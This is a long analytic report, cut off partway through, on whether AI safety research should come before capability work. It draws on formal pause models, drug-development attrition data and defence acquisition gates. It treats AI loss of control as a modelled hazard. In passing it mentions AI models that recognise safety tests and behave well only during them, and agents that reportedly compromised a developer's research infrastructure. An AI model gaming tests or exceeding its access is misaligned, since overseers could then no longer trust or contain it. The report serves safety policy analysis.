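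## What do formal models of AI development say about doing safety research first?

The ordering rule treats oversight research as either succeeding or failing, but partial success may still reduce the danger, and a developer can slow down or pause at many points. Several researchers have modeled this more gradual process. They disagree about when to pause, mainly because they make different assumptions about the downsides of waiting and about when safety research is most productive.

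*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a leading developer from when AI fully automates software engineering to when AI outperforms top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

### Two sources of danger

*State hazard* is the danger of having a model of a given ability. It builds up over time, because a model in use keeps getting chances to act against its developers' intentions. *Step hazard* is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far ability advances, not on how long the advance takes.

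Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which scales down both kinds of hazard:

monthly hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S)

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one. If the monthly hazards add up to H over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

If a developer spends less on capability research throughout and learns nothing about safety in the extra time, it still takes the same steps, so the total step hazard stays the same. But it spends longer with each model, so the total state hazard rises. Steadily slower progress is therefore safer only if people learn enough in the extra time. The results depend on *safety productivity*, which is how much a given amount of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe.

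Gan takes the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The forecasters judge that the chance would fall to about 40% if outside assessors enforced a limit on risk. Gan treats that drop as the result of a 12-month pause and calculates from it that each month of safety research at its usual level removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

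These inputs are judgments, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. The model can only show what would follow if safety research worked about as well as these forecasters think.

### What is a month's pause worth?

During a pause, the step hazard stops but the state hazard continues. Let w be the current model's monthly hazard, A the total hazard still ahead, and m the safety knowledge that people gain in a month. The pause adds w to the total. The new knowledge lowers every later hazard by roughly the fraction m, which removes m × A. So

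value of a month's pause = m × A − w

At the start of the scenario, A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe, and w is only 0.002. With safety research at its usual 5% of computing power, m is 0.086 and a month's pause removes 0.117 of hazard. If the developer also moves its capability research budget into safety, m rises to 0.186 and a month's pause removes 0.255. Safety research then has eleven times as much computing power but progresses only about twice as fast, because returns to computing power diminish strongly in the model.

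A pause becomes less valuable as development goes on, because the current model grows more dangerous while less danger remains ahead. After month 16.7 of the 18, even a short pause devoted to safety research does more harm than good.

A 12-month safety pause at the start adds 2.23 to S, which divides all later hazard by 9.3. The total is then

H = 1.386 ÷ 9.3 + 0.011 = 0.160

where 0.011 is the hazard during the pause itself. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%.

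If safety research achieved nothing and developing AI at full speed still carried a 75% risk of catastrophe, the same pause would raise the risk only to about 76%, because the first model is fairly safe. On catastrophe risk alone, the pause would therefore be worthwhile even if there were only a 2% chance that safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. This leaves out other drawbacks of delay, such as a rival taking the lead.

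### Should the pause come early or late?

People who expect stronger models to speed up safety research have a reason to pause later. Gan compares start dates for a 12-month safety pause, after which the developer resumes its original path. The comparison varies how productive safety research becomes by the end of development and how much early knowledge still applies.

| Safety productivity by the end | Early knowledge that still applies | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
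|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting is clearly better only in the last row, where it lowers the risk by just three points. Higher productivity later is not enough by itself to make waiting better, because knowledge gained later protects against less of the danger.

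Losing half of the early safety knowledge roughly doubles the remaining risk, no matter when the pause begins. In this scenario, how well safety knowledge transfers to stronger models therefore matters more than when the pause starts. The existing evidence on transfer covers only small increases in model size.

Waiting to pause can reduce risk more if development is slower. If full-speed development takes 36 months and both of the last row's assumptions hold, the best time to start the pause is month 26. That leaves a 25% risk, compared with 31% for an immediate pause.

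### Learn first, then replay

Gan's main strategy is *learn-then-replay*. The developer puts all its computing power into safety research for up to a year, then follows its original development schedule, delayed by the time it spent on that research.

As computing power grows, the same pace of capability research takes a smaller share of it in the second stage. In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months. A developer that starts with 100 units might use 50 of them for capability research. A year later it has 400 units, and the same 50 are 12.5% of the total. It can keep the original pace and still spend most of its computing power on safety. The strategy combines front-loading with parallel development, because safety research comes first and then continues alongside capability work.

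Gan uses the strategy to find out whether a regulator could promise both that the monthly hazard will stay at or below 0.0492, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, and that no advance in capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the cap, so research would have to halve it 5.8 times. At the assumed productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months, even if safety research gets all the computing power. Development can last at most 30 months (the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12). If safety productivity is below 57% of the assumed value (17.2 ÷ 30), no policy can meet both the hazard cap and the delay limit.

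That minimum leaves no computing power for building the models. Learn-then-replay allows for building them, and it keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results do not show whether another policy would work.

At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If productivity is as high as Gan assumes, a version with 7.5 months of initial learning also leaves an 8% risk, but customers lose only 4.1% of that value.

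The simpler 12-month pause lowers the total risk to 15% but breaks the cap. The monthly hazard reaches about 0.13 near the end because the developer goes back to its usual small amount of safety research when development resumes. To stay under the cap, the developer has to do a lot of safety research during development as well as before it.

Learn-then-replay also depends on early knowledge staying useful. If half of it no longer applies by the end, productivity must be 7% higher than assumed for the plan to work. In the model, computing power keeps growing whatever the developer does, but a company that earned nothing from customers for 30 months would need outside funding for new chips.

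### What if safety research is less productive?

A pause of fixed length causes a predictable delay, but its effect on risk is uncertain. With a cap on monthly risk, the length of the delay depends on how quickly people learn. In Gan's simulations, a cap that delays development by 12 months at the assumed productivity delays it by 25 months at half that productivity and by 52 months at a quarter.

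A cap can raise the total risk, because small monthly hazards add up over a long period. If safety research is half as productive as assumed and full speed still carries a 75% risk, the cap raises the risk to 82%. However, less productive safety research would probably make full-speed development more dangerous too. If Gan instead keeps the underlying danger of each model the same, full speed carries a 94% risk and the cap lowers it to 88%.

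Gan also compares policies, most of them adjusted to cause a year's delay, under ten sets of assumptions about safety research. A pause devoted to safety research lowers the risk in every case, by between 21 and 68 percentage points. The cap's effect ranges from raising the risk by 24 points to lowering it by 74. Requiring minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety lowers the risk by 15 to 71 points, but would raise it by 5 points if safety research achieved nothing.

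Many people put the full-speed risk far below 75%. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10%. The 57% and 69% thresholds stay the same at those levels only because Gan lowers the cap in proportion.

### Who gives up the computing power?

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) uses the same scenario to ask whether extra computing power for safety should be taken from customers or from capability research.

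Taking computing power for safety research from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each stronger model arrives, though people are also exposed to each existing model for longer. In the main scenario, moving a given amount of computing power to safety research removes 25% more hazard when it comes from capability research than when it comes from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the computing power that capability research will release when it ends.

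If customers will be able to use more than 63.5% of all computing power once development ends, they lose a lot from that delay and should give up the computing power now. If their share will be below 63.5%, some should come from capability research too. Capability research is also the better source whenever it starts with more than 64% of computing power, because each cut then causes less delay.

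Anthropic's accounts suggest this second condition may hold. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes free users and internal use, so the share for research may be below 64%.

The timing of safety research matters more than its source when customers can give up only a little. Gan limits their loss to 11.5% of the services they would receive during development, or about two months' worth. Giving safety research a constant 14.8% of computing power lowers the risk from 75% to 58%. Starting with more than a third and tapering to the usual 5% lowers it to 51% for the same loss of services. Customers lose less from early cuts because models are weaker then and there is less computing power to give up, and the knowledge gained protects against nearly all the later danger.

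At this budget, also allowing cuts to capability research lowers the risk by less than one further point. With a budget six times as large, allowing those cuts lowers the risk by 9 to 16 points.

A developer can therefore do much of its safety research early without delaying any capability. This approach leaves far more risk than the 15% that remains after a 12-month pause, but with the pause, customers get every improvement a year later.

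Someone choosing how to spend a fixed budget may not need to know precisely how productive safety research is. Gan compares plans chosen in advance with the best plans for someone who already knows how safety research works. In ten versions of the scenario, the difference in risk is less than 0.3 points. Productivity greatly affects how much risk remains, but has little effect on which plan within the budget is best.

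There are exceptions. If productivity is below about 16% of the assumed value, slowing capability research makes catastrophe more likely. A plan chosen in advance can also be 5 or 6 points worse than the best one if safety research turns out to speed up capabilities.

### Build quickly, then pause

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which considers only the interests of people now alive, comes close to recommending the opposite. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. People now have about 40 years left on average, and he supposes a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 by ending ageing. On those figures, launching at once gives people more expected years than never launching, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

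Usually, though, a developer can also wait. Waiting gives safety research time to lower the risk, but people keep dying of other causes. If the risk of a launch falls at a continuous yearly rate r, the best time to launch is when it reaches

p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is today's yearly death rate, 1/40, and m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The table applies this formula to a launch that would carry a 50% risk today.

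| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch when the risk is at or below | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Very slow safety research favours an earlier launch because a year's wait prevents fewer deaths than it allows. Very fast research does too, because waiting soon becomes unnecessary. Waits are also short when the initial risk is lower. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is eight months.

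The formula gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as a year now. If people discount future years at 3%, the 9.4-year wait in the table becomes 11.3 years. If they also expect life after the launch to be twice as good, the wait falls to 6.7 years.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety research progresses at a steady rate. He expects a "safety windfall" once researchers can study the final system and use it to help with their work. Progress would be very rapid for weeks or months, stay fast for about another year, and then slow as the easier problems ran out.

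In this version, the best pause often starts when the system is ready and lasts between a few months and a few years. In several scenarios, building the system sooner is also worthwhile because it brings the windfall earlier. But the size of the windfall is an assumption, and a developer that built the system sooner and found no windfall would know less about safety than if it had waited.

Bostrom also replaces the fixed launch date with a policy that responds to safety tests. At first, the decision-maker thinks the system's risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, which average 50%. A system with a risk of 80% has an 80% chance of failing a test. Passing a test at the start would lower the average estimate to about 20%, and failing it would raise the estimate to about 80%. The best policy is to launch soon after good results and keep working after bad ones.

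These tests can identify extremely dangerous systems, but they usually cannot distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They also help only if the developer is willing to act on the results. The model assumes that a dangerous system will not pass a test by recognising it and behaving well.

Bostrom lists several ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it matters. Computing power and better algorithms may also build up during the pause, making progress dangerously fast when development resumes. In learn-then-replay, the developer avoids such a jump by holding development to its original pace, but a real developer would be tempted to use the extra computing power to catch up.

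### Why do the models disagree?

Much of the disagreement is about what is lost by waiting. Bostrom counts deaths from every cause among people now alive, about 2.5% a year. Damon Binder's earlier model (2021) counts only the risk that something else destroys humanity in the meantime. In that model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety research would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as the year's background risk would lower it.

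Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, and launching today would carry a 50% risk that safety research reduces by 10% a year. The developer should then wait about 38 years, until the launch risk is just below 1%. With Bostrom's death rate instead, it should wait 9.4 years and accept a 19% risk. The mathematics is nearly the same, so the difference comes almost entirely from whose deaths count. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival would accept a much longer delay than someone who counts only people alive today.

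Gan assigns no penalty to delay within the 12-month limit and reports losses to customers separately from the risk. These choices favour using the whole year.

The models also differ on when the danger begins. In Bostrom's, a system can cause a catastrophe only once the developer launches it, so a late pause gives researchers time to study it safely. In Gan's, having the system is dangerous even before launch. Near the end of full-speed development, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month, so a developer who paused there would face a 45% chance of catastrophe within a month if the hazard stayed at that rate. The case for a late pause therefore depends on how well a developer can contain a system it has not released. Containment is not a safe assumption, because OpenAI's agents compromised the company's research infrastructure from inside.

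Gan also assumes that the danger ends when development is complete, perhaps because AI that people still control can help align its successors. If the danger continued, safety knowledge gained late would also reduce risk after development, so late delays would be more useful.

The models also differ on whether to fix the policy in advance. Gan's regulator commits to a rule before anyone knows how productive safety research is, while Bostrom's decision-maker responds to each test. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a speed limit that changes as people learn about a technology's dangers. Gan reports that this limit gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning. A developer that could trust its tests would have good reason to prefer such a limit to a fixed-length pause.

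In Gan's and Bostrom's models, safety research makes gradual progress. If alignment instead needs a single breakthrough, a year of research might remove nearly all the danger or none of it. Such research would need about an 80% chance of success within the year to match the 15% risk that remains after Gan's 12-month pause. With the 40% chance used in the ordering example, the average risk would be about 45%. That figure assumes the developer goes ahead even when the research fails, as the developer in Gan's model always does. A developer that could recognise the failure and stop would avoid most of that risk.

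## What does drug development show about testing the riskiest assumption early?

Most drug projects fail, and for decades drug companies have looked for ways to find the failures sooner. Their experience is a practical test of the ordering rule in a field with far more data than AI alignment.

### From target to approval

A drug project usually begins with a *target*, typically a protein that researchers think plays a part in a disease. Chemists look for molecules that act on the target, and biologists test the best ones in cells and animals. If a molecule still looks promising, the company tries it in people. *Phase 0 trials/ Intra-Target-Microdosing (ITM) and the lung* describes the usual three phases:

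1. In Phase I, doctors give rising doses to a few people, generally healthy volunteers, mainly to check safety.
2. In Phase II, they give the drug to a small group of patients to see whether it works and at what dose.
3. In Phase III, they repeat the test on many more patients.

The company then asks a regulator, such as the American Food and Drug Administration, for approval.

*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) found that the median clinical trial lasts 1.6 years in Phase I, 2.9 years in Phase II and 3.8 years in Phase III. Phase III trials also cost the most. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading companies spend about $6.1 billion on research and development for every new drug. Much of that money is spent on drugs that never reach patients.

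*Attrition* is the share of projects that fail at each stage. Wong and colleagues estimated success rates from the records of more than 21,000 compounds. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) gives more recent figures for each phase and covers nearly 11,000 drug programmes.

| Estimate | Years | Pass Phase I | Pass Phase II | Pass Phase III | Win approval after applying | Overall |
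|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | 66% | 58% | 59%, including approval | – | 13.8% |
| Chancellor | 2014–2023 | 47% | 28% | 55% | 92% | 6.7% |
| Schuhmacher and colleagues | 2006–2022 | – | – | – | – | 14.3% |

The estimates differ partly because researchers count different things. *Clinical development success rates for investigational drugs* (2014) gives the example of an antibody tested against four cancers and approved for one. The success rate is 25% if each disease counts separately, but 100% if only the drug's main use counts. Schuhmacher and colleagues count each drug once and cover only 18 large companies.

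If a drug appears in Phase III but has no Phase II record, Wong and colleagues assume that it passed Phase II. Without that assumption, the same data give an overall success rate of 6.9% rather than 13.8%. Their success rates for the individual phases multiply to 23%, which is higher than their overall rate because the two are counted differently. The phase rates count a drug that has reached Phase II as a Phase I success even if its trials are still running, whereas the overall rate leaves out every unfinished programme.

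The type of drug makes an even larger difference. Wong and colleagues found success rates of 3.4% for cancer drugs and 33.4% for vaccines against infectious diseases, so an industry average is a poor guide to any single project.

### Quick win, fast fail

Most drugs that fail late do so because they don't work well enough. Shih (2018) reports that lack of efficacy accounted for about 50–60% of failures in Phases II and III throughout 2008–2015, with no clear improvement. The riskiest assumption is usually that acting on the drug's biological target will help patients, and a company cannot test this properly until it gives the drug to people with the disease.

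In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly recommended an approach they called "quick win, fast fail". Under this approach, a company spends more on early evidence that a drug works in people (*proof of concept*), so that more failures happen before the expensive trials.

Suppose a company has 100 candidate drugs, of which 30 work, and late trials cost 100 units per drug. Putting every candidate through late trials costs 10,000 units, or about 333 per working drug. If a perfect early test costs 10 units per candidate, the company spends 1,000 on early tests and 3,000 on late trials, or about 133 per working drug. This is the simplest case of the ordering rule, which is to start with a cheap test that most candidates fail.

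To save time, drug companies often start other work before testing their riskiest assumption, that the drug works. McKinsey's *The road to positive R&D returns* points out that they often begin two-year cancer-safety studies before proof of concept, and waste the money if the drug then fails. Waiting would save that money, but might delay a drug that works.

Stopping a weak project also frees staff and money for a better one. *Torching the Haystack* (2012) models this effect and finds that failing faster lowers both the expected cost and time to market. In *Schrödinger's Pipeline and the Outsourcing of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues (2020) argue that speeding up successful drugs can have the opposite effect, because failing drugs still clog the pipeline. They note that development times halved during the industry's push for speed in the 1990s while research productivity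 fell, though other changes in the industry could explain the fall.

### What happened where companies tried it?

*Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014) reviews the company's projects from 2005 to 2010 and identifies five things a project must get right: the target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. AstraZeneca then judged its projects against these criteria. Its success rate from choosing a molecule to completing Phase III rose from 4% in 2005–2010 to 19% in 2012–2016. PharmaTimes' *What goes up…* gives the industry average as 6%.

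That is a large improvement, but it is hard to say how much of it came from testing the riskiest assumption early. AstraZeneca started below the industry average, so some recovery was likely whatever it did. It also changed how it chose targets, designed molecules and tested safety in the same period. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) adds that the results cover well-established targets and conventional kinds of drug, and that unfamiliar biology would be a better test.

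The second period, 2012 to 2016, is also short. A drug takes eight to ten years to go from its first human trial to approval, so few molecules can have done so in that time. The 19% presumably combines the results of different molecules at different stages. Schuhmacher and colleagues followed drugs from Phase I to approval and put AstraZeneca's success rate at 13.2% for 2006–2022, slightly below the average for large companies. That range includes years before the reform, so the figure does not show that the reform failed.

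Eli Lilly tried a purer form of the idea with Chorus, a small and largely independent unit that takes drugs only as far as proof of concept (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015, *A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D*). Roger Longman wrote in the trade magazine *In Vivo* that Chorus did only the work needed for proof of concept and skipped many of the preparations for later trials.

By the end of 2007, Chorus had finished work on seven molecules. It recommended four for full development and advised Lilly to drop the other three. It worked almost twice as fast as Lilly's standard process, at less than a third of the cost. But seven molecules are too few to show whether its recommendations were better, and Lilly did not assign molecules to the two processes at random. Chorus also saved some of the time by postponing preparations that a successful drug still needs.

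Pfizer reports an even larger change. According to *Challenges and potential of using digital biomarkers in healthcare and clinical trials*, its Phase II success rate rose from 19% to 53% after it began relying on biomarkers, measurable signs in the body of how a disease or drug is acting. This is another before-and-after comparison within one company.

Comparisons between drugs give more mixed results. Wong and colleagues found that drugs had a 10.3% chance of approval when researchers used biomarkers to choose patients, compared with 5.5% otherwise. When they also counted trials that were evaluating new biomarkers, the advantage disappeared. A measurement may therefore help a good deal only after researchers have validated it.

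If failing faster had transformed the whole industry, drugs that passed Phase I should now do better in later trials. Chancellor finds that the Phase I success rate fell from over 75% in 2006–2008 to below 40% in 2021–2023, partly because companies now look for signs of efficacy in Phase I. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* notes that Phase I is still largely a safety check, so early efficacy testing cannot explain the whole drop. But success rates in Phases II and III fell as well. Companies may be working on harder diseases, which would hide any benefit from better early tests.

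AI has so far helped most with the first stage. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that 75% of AI-enabled drug programmes at small companies passed Phase I in the latest three-year period, well above similar programmes without AI. The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, which mainly tests efficacy. A larger share of AI-enabled drugs therefore gets through both phases, but there is no sign yet that AI helps with the hardest question, whether the drug works. The sample is small, and success rates across the industry did not change in 2025.

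### An early test that seems to work

Human genetics provides some of the best evidence about targets. If people with a particular variant of a gene are more likely to get a disease, a drug that acts on the gene's protein has a better chance of affecting the disease. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel, Painter and colleagues, 2024) matched genetic findings to 29,476 pairs of targets and diseases, and found that drugs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely to go from Phase I to launch. If 10% of drugs without genetic support reached launch, 26% of those with it would, and about three in four would still fail.

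The effect was strongest in Phases II and III, where efficacy matters most. *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?* (King, Davis and Degner, 2019) had also found that genetic support more than doubled the chance of approval when the gene responsible was clear. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* finds that trials that stopped early were less likely to have genetic support.

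Most of this evidence is retrospective. Researchers usually discovered the genetic link after the drug programme had begun, so the studies did not test whether companies do better when they choose targets by genetics. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* makes this objection to the earlier studies. King and colleagues partly answer it, because genetic links in their data also predicted later successes for diseases caused by a single gene.

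Companies have been slow to use the test. Minikel and colleagues found genetic support for only 4.8% of the target–disease pairs in active trials, hardly more than the 4.2% among pairs no longer in development. One reason is that most of the genetic evidence is recent. When a genetic discovery led to a drug programme, the first trial came an average of 13 years later.

Genetic evidence is probably a good predictor of whether a drug will work because it comes from people, while mice and cells in a dish are only stand-ins for them. Early alignment research also relies on stand-ins, and nobody has found an equivalent of human genetics that would give early evidence about much stronger models.

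### When an early test misleads

An early test saves money only if it can tell good candidates from bad ones. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, call this *predictive validity* and measure it as the correlation between candidates' scores on an early test and on a later, more definitive one. In the drug industry, the final standard is often regulatory approval.

The earlier example shows what happens as the early test gets worse. It still costs 10, late trials still cost 100, and 30 of the 100 candidates work.

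| Early test | Good drugs that pass | Bad drugs that pass | Working drugs found | Cost per working drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 30 | 333 |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 30 | 133 |
| Fairly good | 80% | 30% | 24 | 229 |
| Poor | 60% | 50% | 18 | 350 |

With the poor test, the company discards 12 good drugs, sends 35 bad ones to late trials and pays more for each success than if it had skipped the test. The advice to fail fast therefore depends on having an early test that is accurate enough.

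Scannell and Bosley describe the effect of a test with a simple formula:

good-to-bad ratio afterwards = good-to-bad ratio before × (share of good that pass ÷ share of bad that pass)

The fairly good test passes 24 of 30 good candidates and 21 of 70 bad ones, or 1.14 good candidates for every bad one. A second test of the same quality would raise that ratio to about 3 if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, but it would add nothing if it made the same mistakes.

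When successes are rare, small changes in predictive validity have large effects. In Scannell and Bosley's model, a change of 0.1 in the correlation can outweigh a tenfold, or even hundredfold, change in how many candidates a company can screen. They offer this as an explanation for why the cost of each new drug rose nearly a hundredfold after inflation between 1950 and 2010, even though the tools for finding drugs became much faster and cheaper.

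The explanation is a hypothesis, and rising costs could have other causes. But it should worry anyone who hopes AI agents will solve alignment by trying many more ideas. If the agents' scores correlate poorly with safety in stronger models, modestly improving the scoring may help more than running a hundred times as many experiments.

A bad early test can also look successful for years, because companies usually judge each stage by how well its candidates do at the next stage, not by how many eventually become approved drugs. If a screening test predicts results in mice but not in people, the mouse results will seem to confirm that the test works.

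Scannell and Bosley suggest that good tests also tend to become redundant. When researchers have a reliable model of a disease, they find effective treatments and move on, so the diseases left to work on are those with poor models. Alignment researchers may similarly fix the faults that benchmarks measure well, so that the remaining faults are increasingly those with no good test.

### Why companies keep failing projects alive

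Even an accurate test saves nothing if the company ignores a bad result. McMeekin and colleagues call reluctance to end failing projects *progression bias* and describe large drug companies as notoriously prone to it. Peck, Lendrem and colleagues partly blame performance targets in *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (2015). Rewarding staff for moving drugs into the next phase gives them a reason to advance weak ones.

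Trial lengths fit this account. Wong and colleagues found that Phase II trials of drugs that went no further ended about eight months sooner than trials of drugs that advanced. In Phase III, trials of unsuccessful drugs ran about three months longer. Companies may be less willing to stop a trial once they have spent heavily, although unclear results could also make a trial take longer.

Research on a single drug can show the same pattern. *Inefficiencies and Patient Burdens in the Development of the Targeted Cancer Drug* reviews trials of sorafenib, which works against some cancers. Researchers kept trying it against lung cancer, breast cancer and a type of brain tumour without success. The review suggests that the need for new treatments may have encouraged them to persist. Some persistence is reasonable when nobody knows whether the approach is bad or the problem is hard, but continuing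 also burdens patients.

Many large companies hoped to avoid progression bias by buying drugs from start-ups. McMeekin and colleagues expect the bias to be stronger in start-ups, because a company with a single drug has nothing else to work on, and owners who hope to sell the company gain by playing down the risks. They infer this from incentives and do not measure the bias in either kind of company.

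Peck and colleagues recommend that companies calculate what a failing project prevents them from doing and treat ending it as a gain. They also want staff to learn how their early decisions turned out, because a drug takes a decade to develop and few would otherwise find out. An AI developer could adopt both practices at fairly little expense.

### How far does the comparison hold?

Unlike alignment researchers, drug companies have a record of thousands of earlier attempts from which to estimate their chances of success, and the estimates in the first table still differ by a factor of two.

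Much of the benefit of failing fast also comes from moving on to the next candidate. Researchers who drop one oversight method can likewise try another, but this doesn't help if the problem as a whole can't be solved. Suppose they try 20 methods, each with a 10% chance of working. If the chances are independent, at least one method works 88% of the time. But if each method's 10% already accounts for a 30% risk that the whole problem is impossible, the figure falls to 67%, and trying more methods could never raise it above 70%.

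Companies also usually choose a drug trial's measured endpoint, such as survival or blood pressure, before the trial begins. Oversight research has no agreed result that would count as failure. An AI model may also detect a test and behave better during it, whereas a drug's chemistry doesn't change when it is observed.

Another difference is that drug companies can check their early tests against later trials. In Chancellor's figures, only about half of the drugs that pass Phase II win approval, and Phase III exposes most of the others before they go on sale. An AI developer might have no equivalent of Phase III, because the next real test of its oversight method could be the release itself. If its early test were as fallible as Phase II, the developer would need a much stricter pass mark than drug companies use there, even if that meant rejecting some methods that work.

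Developers could still measure the predictive validity of some tests by recording what each test predicted about one generation of models and comparing those predictions with the faults people found after release. This would take years and would miss any fault that only stronger models have, but it would show which tests deserve the most weight.

The most important difference may be that drug companies need an outside regulator's approval. A company that ignores a failed efficacy trial still has to persuade the regulator, so it mostly wastes its own money and trial patients' time. An AI developer can generally release a model without first proving to anyone else that its oversight works. The incentives also differ, because a drug that fails Phase II has little commercial value for that disease, while an AI system may be just as useful to customers even if the research on overseeing it has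 failed.

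## What has it cost to learn late that a prerequisite was missing?

A drug company that tests its riskiest assumption too late mostly wastes the money it spent on trials. On a large engineering project, the same mistake can leave a government with ships or buildings that it cannot use as planned. Governments often ignore the formal methods that engineers have for avoiding this mistake.

### Gates and readiness levels

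*Stage-gating* divides a project into stages with a gate after each one, and managers release money for the next stage only once the project has passed. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommends three gates for new weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2018) sets them out:

1. Before development starts, the available technology, time and money match what the customer needs.
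2. By the main design review, the design is stable and performs as expected.
3. Before production starts, the manufacturer can meet its targets for cost, schedule and quality.

Engineers judge whether a technology is ready for the first gate by its *technology readiness level*, on a scale from 1 to 9. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. At level 4, the main components work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in conditions resembling real use, and at level 7, a prototype works in real operating conditions. At level 9, the technology has succeeded in actual missions. GAO generally counts a technology as mature at level 7, but it accepts level 6 for satellites because testing in space is difficult.

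The scale measures what engineers have demonstrated so far, which may be a poor guide to how hard the next step will be. Of two technologies at level 4, one might need another year and the other might never work. Scalable oversight would probably score about 4, since researchers have tested it mainly on tasks with known answers. They also face the same difficulty as the satellite builders, because nobody can yet test oversight on a superhuman system.

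### What happens when weapons programmes start too early?

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes, which together cost more than $2.4 trillion. Major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability. To speed things up, the Pentagon created a fast track for weapons that it can prototype or field within five years.

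Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programmes entered the fast track with immature technologies, some at only readiness level 3 or 4. Of the eight still on it, seven have yet to mature those technologies. The F-15EX fighter entered with technologies at level 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. The Army took seven years to identify the critical technologies in its XM30 infantry vehicle, and then found that several were immature.

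GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) found that costs rose by 32.3% in programmes that began development with immature technologies and by 2.6% in those that began with mature ones. But only 16% of the systems had fully mature technologies at the start, so the 2.6% figure is based on ten programmes at most.

GAO's *Defense Acquisitions Annual Assessment* (2020) compares programmes that completed certain steps on time with programmes that did not.

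| Step | Change in unit cost if completed | Change in unit cost if not | Schedule growth if completed | Schedule growth if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First design review before development starts | −13.1% | +33.6% | 11.6% | 46.3% |
| 90% of drawings finished by the main design review | −5.5% | +45.1% | 10.3% | 50.3% |
| Full prototype tested by the main design review | – | – | 13.3% | 43.2% |

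These estimates are not very stable. By 2022, the advantage from an early design review had shrunk from 47 to 36 points on cost and from 35 to 31 points on schedule, according to figures in Defense One (2022). GAO's 2018 version of the analysis used only 15 programmes.

### Is immature technology the cause?

Programmes that rush ahead may also differ in other ways, such as being more ambitious, which would make them more likely to run over budget whatever order they follow. Katz, Sarkani and colleagues (2015), in *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost*, found that starting with mature technology was linked to shorter delays but not to lower cost growth, while a mature design was linked to both.

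Competition for money may explain part of the pattern. *Root Causes of Cost Growth in Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2022) examined 156 completed programmes. Among those approved between 1987 and 2009, unit costs grew by an average of 37% if defence money was scarce at approval and 2% if it was plentiful. That gap is about as wide as the one GAO found between immature and mature technologies.

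McNicol attributes cost growth to managers who compete for scarce money by presenting unrealistically cheap plans, and to senior officials who approve them. In *A Reduced Form Model of Cost Growth of Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (McNicol, 2019), the manager picks whichever optimistic assumptions seem least risky, and these may or may not concern the maturity of the technology. Immature technology could therefore be partly a symptom of the same pressure that raises costs in other ways. If so, strictly requiring mature technology might lead managers to make optimistic assumptions about something else, such as the production schedule.

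GAO's evidence is still a good reason to check a prerequisite early, especially if the main concern is delay. But it does not show that a gate would save close to 30% of a programme's cost. Individual projects show more clearly who knew what, and when.

### Ships without their equipment

The US Navy planned the Littoral Combat Ship as a fast, inexpensive vessel for coastal waters. Each ship would carry one of three interchangeable sets of equipment, called mission packages, for fighting surface vessels, clearing mines or hunting submarines. The Navy expected all three to be ready by 2010.

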